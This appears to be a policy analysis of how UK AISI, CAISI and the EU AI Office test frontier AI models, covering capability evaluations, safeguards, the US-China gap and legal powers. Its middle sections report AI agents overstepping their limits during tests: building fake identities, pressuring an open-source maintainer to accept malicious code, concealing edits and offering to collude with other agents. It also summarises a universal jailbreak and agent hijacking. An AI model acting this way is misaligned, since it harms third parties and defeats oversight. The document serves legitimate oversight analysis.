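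Quinn's article also described the model as struggling with complex attack chains, which was soon out of date. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had done better and completed both of the institute's ranges. UK AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above that trend, although the institute couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

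OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made Anthropic's caution about Mythos harder to assess. UK AISI found the two models comparable, and Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user. If he is right, Anthropic was withholding an ability that people could already get elsewhere.

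But the capability tests could not show which company had made the right decision. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the tests don't necessarily reflect what the public can use, and the case for releasing GPT-5.5 depended on how well its safeguards worked.

### Safeguards, and whether a repair holds

UK AISI tested those safeguards separately. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including requests spread over several turns in which the model acted as an agent.

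A criminal might need longer than the six hours the government team took, because the testers were specialists and such teams often know more about a developer's defences than an outsider would. Even after a jailbreak, the developer can still detect and ban suspicious accounts. But six hours is not much for a state-backed or serious criminal group, and once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

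OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that the company tries to make them hard to find. Finding one is therefore not surprising in itself. On this view, "the safeguards work" is a claim about how much time and skill an attacker needs. The six-hour figure is useful because it measures this directly.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Repeating the test would have been useful, because a fix can block the attack that testers reported but leave similar attacks working. UK AISI reportedly could not do this because the version it had for testing had a configuration problem. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch suggests that OpenAI caused the problem on purpose. But the public has only OpenAI's word for how well the new safeguards work, since the published measurement covers the old ones. The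 updates might have increased the time needed for an attack from six hours to several weeks, or hardly at all.

OpenAI reports that four private companies tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, for jailbreaks. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which made it easier to look for weak points, but none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are better evidence than a company's own tests, but the developer picks the private companies and also defined what counted as a failure in the jailbreak tests.

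### What CAISI has published about American models

CAISI's public record on American models is older and smaller. In late 2024, CAISI and UK AISI published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI still lists both evaluations among its posts.

In the clearest example of a flaw found and repaired, OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent had access to during a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote the same month that tests by CAISI and UK AISI had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

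These cases show that the American centre can find problems that matter to a developer. But outsiders have to rely on the companies' own descriptions of how they fixed them.

Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list flaws found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that the American centre had stopped finding flaws, because developers write the cards and may leave findings out, and CAISI may have reported its findings only to officials. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline in 2026. The results of that test are not public.

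### What the agents did on the live internet

Developers also make claims about what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. They train models to stay within their instructions and the law, which they call alignment. UK AISI ran tests in July 2026 to compare an old cyber range with a new one, but the tests ended up providing evidence about alignment.

The institute did 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

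In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

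The incident began on 25 July and ended on 28 July, when the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour. The agents had been active for several days because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). This sevenfold gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the runs don't give a reliable estimate of its size. A significance test would treat the runs as independent, but some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

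People also disagreed about how surprising this was. Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when the testers had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. He has a point about the institute's precautions, and UK AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so that the agent believed it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task.

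These faults explain how the attacks became possible better than why an agent chose to make them. Switching off filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity is not an instruction to deceive a stranger, and nobody had told this model to do so. Some agents also went outside the permitted limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI says it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which means the testers had themselves been relying on the developers' training.

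The tests don't show how often a customer would encounter this behaviour. UK AISI says that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it used, and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks it is in a game is less alarming than one that knows it isn't, but the harm to the maintainer would have been the same.

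Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as UK AISI. Anthropic had already been investigating incidents in its own cyber tests, and hired METR to examine them independently, with access to transcripts and employees. Anthropic said its published assessment did not cover the UK AISI incident, but that it planned to assess those transcripts too. UK AISI also intended to have METR review its handling of the incident, and on 23 October it published its own examination of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

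### GPT-6 Astra: two measurements that seem to disagree

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. Whether these statements conflict depends on how each organization got its result.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to models. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, had Astra and Sol each redo that step, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra had 34 serious cases, such as deleting data without permission or getting around a security control, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

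UK AISI designed its test after the summer's incidents. It gave Astra hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated all the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach anyone real. The testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

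| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated office coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% | OpenAI |
| Simulated attacks, when the instructions did not mention internet access | 60 of 499 | not given in the card | UK AISI |
| Simulated attacks, when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly | 2 of 500 | not given in the card | UK AISI |
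| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | UK AISI |
| Obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning | 93% | 48% | UK AISI |

Both sides could be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office work but worse when it faces a hard hacking problem with unclear limits. Serious misbehaviour was rare in OpenAI's tasks, so they reveal little about unusual situations. UK AISI deliberately tested an unusual situation, and its rates are weak evidence of how often such situations arise. OpenAI's general statement that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions still seems too broad, because UK AISI found an exception in the field where OpenAI considers the model most dangerous.

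In the British test, a more explicit ban on internet access cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. By the Wilson formula, the underlying rate with the ban is probably between 0.1% and 1.4%. Astra can therefore follow a clearly stated limit, which fits OpenAI's claim. But its reasoning also frequently addressed the scope of its task, and it still often went beyond that scope, so a failure to consider scope doesn't fully explain the problem.

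One objection to the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes because it had spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. UK AISI accepts this and was running further experiments. It adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. OpenAI's test has a similar weakness, since Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

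The public version of Astra also differs in that OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause or end a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour, though the company warns that the monitor may miss things or act too late. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it needs less written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. The British findings in the last two rows of the table support this. However, UK AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring, and said that it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

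### How the findings appear in system cards

OpenAI's system card for Astra has two sections on UK AISI's findings, one on alignment and one on monitoring. The company included unflattering details, such as the fake identities Astra created in simulation, and the institute's own account of its limits. Anyone deciding whether to use Astra can read the findings alongside OpenAI's claims instead of having to search for them on a government website.

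But a reader in a hurry could easily miss them. OpenAI opens the card with seven points about the safety of the release. The third is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and none mentions UK AISI or the simulated supply-chain attacks. The section on the attacks also gives no result for Sol, so the reader cannot tell that the older model did better on this kind of test. UK AISI published that comparison 25 days after the release. It may not have had the figures earlier, as it complained of limited time for some of its work on Astra.

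The developer can also revise the card at any time. On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI changed the alignment section to say more about the limits of its tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. This was an improvement, and OpenAI recorded it in a public log. But when a testing body publishes only through system cards, the developer decides where the findings appear and what claims surround them.

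### Finding flaws, checking repairs and judging the risk

These cases involve three kinds of work. A tester can show that a safeguard has a flaw by breaking it once. To verify a repair, the tester has to examine the final version, try variations on the original attack and keep trying long enough that failed attacks are good evidence the repair works. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires evidence about every serious danger, an idea of the benefits and a standard for how much risk is too much.

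UK AISI and CAISI have both found flaws, some of which are public. Their record of verifying repairs is much poorer. UK AISI tried to verify the repairs to GPT-5.5 but could not finish, and the public descriptions of the repairs to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's safeguards come from the developers. Repairs tend to come late, when the company wants to release its model and testers have little time left.

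Neither body has publicly judged the overall risk in any of these cases, and UK AISI deliberately avoids doing so. It would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, and it said its alignment tests of Astra covered only a small range of undesired behaviour. This is good scientific practice, but it leaves the decision with the developer. An internal OpenAI committee made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. They relied on a report that OpenAI keeps partly secret because some details could help attackers. OpenAI also issued the year's starkest warning about Astra, concluding after its own investigation that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which it can develop new attacks on well-protected systems without human help.

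No public account of these cases describes a government tester's finding delaying a release. Anthropic had decided to hold back Mythos Preview before UK AISI published anything about it. When OpenAI released Astra, the card already described the simulated attacks. The US government did delay GPT-5.6 and impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence.

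Testers may have had more effect in private. A company that postponed a launch for a week to fix a problem the testers had found would have little reason to announce the cause. UK AISI's jailbreak led OpenAI to change GPT-5.5's safeguards, but only OpenAI, and perhaps the institute, could say whether it also delayed the company.

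## Do government testers judge domestic and foreign models alike?

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models than about American ones. Its best-known reports cover models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and include American models mainly for comparison. There is little sign that CAISI measures Chinese models more harshly, but there is good evidence that it is freer to publish its findings about them.

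### The instruction to publish

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued America's AI Action Plan, which, among other tasks, directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Representative Ro Khanna later quoted this task in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). "Alignment" here means agreement with the party's positions. The words "as appropriate" allow the government to withhold an evaluation.

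The plan also directed CAISI to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But in NIST's summary, the instruction to publish applies only to Chinese models.

### What CAISI found

In the first report, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. It solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for the same results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

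The differences in security were larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

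CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported in December that the model had been the most capable Chinese one at its release. It solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. However, it scored 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, higher than every American model in the comparison.

CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship depended on the language. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had expanded its question set since the DeepSeek report, so the two reports' censorship scores are not directly comparable.

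The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. This time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The report contained no censorship results.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this omission in his letter of 13 August 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and asked whether it would test future ones for propaganda. The letter also raised CAISI's leadership and the publication halt.

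Khanna is right about the published reports. Neither CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) nor its Kimi K3 assessment covers censorship. CAISI may still be testing for censorship without publishing the results. The omission makes it harder to argue that CAISI publishes whatever embarrasses Chinese developers, because its earlier censorship findings were among the most embarrassing.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

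CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end of the published estimates. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and said the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. Its figure isn't specific to China, since American companies also release open-weight models.

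DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Fellows at the council thought the US lead over China was about seven months.

| Who estimated it | Models | Subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five, from hacking to mathematics | About 8 months |
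| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four, without abstract reasoning | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | General capability | 3 to 6 months |

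### Which benchmarks count

Much of the eight-month gap comes from a few tests. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attributed DeepSeek V4 Pro's low overall score to three benchmarks, which stand out in CAISI's own results.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
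| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% | 0–3 |

Florian Brand, who wrote most of this criticism, doubted each of the three benchmarks for a different reason. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand also thought the test set-ups were too simple, because CAISI gave models a basic tool-use program instead of the more elaborate coding software their developers train them to use. CAISI used the same set-up for every model to keep the comparison fair, but this can still distort the gap if it lowers some models' scores more than others'.

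The three benchmarks deserve much of their influence, though. Both models get nearly full marks in mathematics, so those tests barely distinguish them. Epoch AI also points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. If so, tests that leave out private benchmarks understate the gap. But because PortBench is private, outsiders have to take CAISI's word that it is a fair test.

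CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was only six months older. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks CAISI reported for both, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on hacking. For the new calculation, CAISI had left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak subjects, and added ExploitBench. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

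### Which models and dates to compare

The choice of reference model can matter even more than the choice of tasks, as the cost comparisons show. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than that model. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar results on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison would be more useful to a company choosing between cheap models, while someone worried about the cost of hacking would learn more from UK AISI's.

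DeepSeek also did worse on one cyber range than the British headline lag of four to seven months suggests. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro performed worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading cyber models even when new. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this range, which is close to CAISI's figure.

Epoch AI's method tends to give a shorter gap. For each day of its study period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is easier to pass when the scores are less certain.

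Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but Epoch's rule may count a difference that small as a tie. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap grew from four months to six. Epoch adds that leading American companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

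Other choices can make the gap look too large. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score probably did so partly by luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get that lucky early result. It is also unclear which date to assign to a gap. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but that figure could describe the gap at either model's release.

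These choices can explain most of the disagreement without bias. When the US and British centres tested nearly the same thing, both found GLM-5.2 about as good at narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 overall also matches Epoch's stricter figure. If CAISI were slanting its measurements against Chinese developers, its results in these comparisons should be worse for them than other testers' results. The agreement with the British centre is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent tester would be, because the two centres work closely together.

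The experts who distrust CAISI's number don't agree on a better one. Nathan Lambert, Brand's co-author, thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to using any single number for the gap, because it hides which abilities the models have.

### Do the reports serve industrial policy?

The best evidence on whether government testers judge domestic and foreign models alike comes from the officials in charge. When CAISI's DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". He also called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which goes well beyond comparing benchmark scores. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that CAISI had not tested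 DeepSeek's newer V3.2.

Lutnick used the Kimi K3 assessment in a similar way. He posted that it showed the model was still behind America's leading ones, and he credited that lead to American innovators and technologists. His first claim fairly summarized the cyber results, but the assessment also found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

Six days before the assessment came out, White House technology adviser David Sacks had argued almost the opposite. He warned that Kimi K3 showed the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A narrow US lead helped his case for light regulation.

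People outside the administration also use the results to support policies they favor. Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped the 2025 report would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. CFR's Chris McGuire took DeepSeek V4's lag as evidence that American chip export controls were working and should be tightened. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he said the joint assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. These uses give officials a reason to care which measurements CAISI makes and publishes, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

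*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) is the harshest criticism of the first report. Eric Hartford develops uncensored open models, so he has an interest in the dispute. He called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which doesn't have to send data anywhere. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer the findings on hijacking and jailbreaks, which concern weaknesses in the model itself. Hartford also stressed that NIST had found no backdoors or spyware in the models, though NIST didn't claim otherwise in its key findings.

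Some of his other objections are mistaken or only partly right. He said CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but it had included OpenAI's gpt-oss. He is right that it left out models such as Llama and Mistral. Including them would have helped to show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were common among open models. His complaint about private benchmarks is the same as Brand's and has the same answer.

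Hartford's best point is that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. It measured how often models from both countries repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and, unsurprisingly, found that the Chinese models did so more often. That finding is useful, particularly to people who get news from chatbots. But without similar questions about the American government's preferred narratives, it can't show that American models are politically neutral.

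CAISI is not known to have replied to Hartford directly, but its later work addresses part of the criticism. It published its scoring method for V4 Pro and committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. A centre that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish this.

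CAISI treated the two countries' models differently in its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests. It tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added filters, as it would work for someone who hosted it themselves. CAISI acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether that service is less safe than an American one.

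The Kimi K3 assessment has an additional defence against charges of bias, because UK AISI and CAISI both signed it. UK AISI answers to a different government and built one of the two tests, so it would have been hard for American officials to distort the results without British staff noticing. But Britain is a close American ally, and its signature covers only the cyber results for one model, not the DeepSeek reports or CAISI's decisions about what to publish.

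American and Chinese models get the most unequal treatment in decisions about what to publish. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report and the Kimi K3 assessment, both on Chinese models, in July 2026, the month after officials told it to stop publishing model assessments. Its results for the Anthropic model that went offline that year remain private. UK AISI has published critical findings about named models from both countries. Americans can learn from their own government that GLM-5.2 will help develop exploits, but they learned from the British government how quickly experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards.

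## What can these bodies require of developers, and how far do they depend on them?

CAISI and UK AISI need developers' consent to test unreleased models. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, but by October 2026 it was only known to have asked them for information. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, officials outside CAISI made the decision.

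### What the access agreements cover

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

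CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of the terms, although the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website the same month.

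The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and some tests can take place in classified settings. These agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

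NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Far fewer have been published.

NIST's announcement does not include most of the terms that would help outsiders judge CAISI's independence. It does not state how long CAISI has with a model before release, whether the company must provide the final version, how much CAISI learns about the model's training, what CAISI must keep confidential, or how a company can end the agreement.

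The announcement also doesn't specify whether a developer can see or correct a report. A right to check facts could improve a report, since a developer may notice that a faulty test set-up made its model fail. A right to approve the text would let the developer delay or weaken an embarrassing finding. The public doesn't know whether CAISI's partners have either right.

UK AISI's access is easier to judge from its published work. Developers have given it early versions of models and turned off filters for its tests, but it has sometimes lacked the time or a working copy to finish them. According to Transformer, the two centres have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so one centre's access may sometimes help the other.

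### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office does not need a developer's consent to examine a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how its powers escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and other information. If these are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

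A company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can face a fine under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers in their dealings with the office, so he is more likely to have seen the letters.

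One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

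The letters were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes. The Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same applies to models, the office began with its mildest option.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission thought the companies had not volunteered enough information, according to the report, which is cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The questions covered the same subjects as the August safety requests, so they may have been part of the same letters. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

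These incidents also exposed a possible gap in the office's powers. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some experts think it doesn't cover the incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer might challenge that in court. Although CAISI has no legal powers, it may get unreleased models more easily than the European regulator does.

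| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Legally uncertain |
| Documents and information | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand them |
| Changes to a model | Can suggest them | Can suggest them | Can order them |
| Restrictions on a model | No power of its own | No power | Can restrict it in the EU |
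| Fines | None | None | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |

The office also accepts whistleblower reports and complaints, including complaints from businesses that build products on a developer's model. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. These sources could alert the office to problems that a developer would rather not disclose. But the office needs people who can test frontier models to investigate these problems properly, and its safety unit is small.

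### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The US administration considered compulsory testing but decided against it. An earlier draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the consultancy BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June.

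Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. These were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, which is responsible for protecting civilian government networks). They had to consult NIST's director, among others. The order does not mention CAISI.

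The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose these partners.

The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

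The order is less clear about who can share the results. It directs the three departments to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read this as leaving the decision to the NSA director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The order's next sentence does assign "such a determination" to the director, but that phrase more naturally refers to which models cross the threshold. On either reading, CAISI doesn't control the classified results and the public isn't an intended recipient. The order doesn't stop CAISI from publishing its own unclassified tests.

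The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. Collecting in federal systems sensitive details about models would also create a new target for attackers.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials presented it to a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

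The White House planned to share the details of its framework for testing AI models only with participating companies, according to sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order classifies the benchmarking and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

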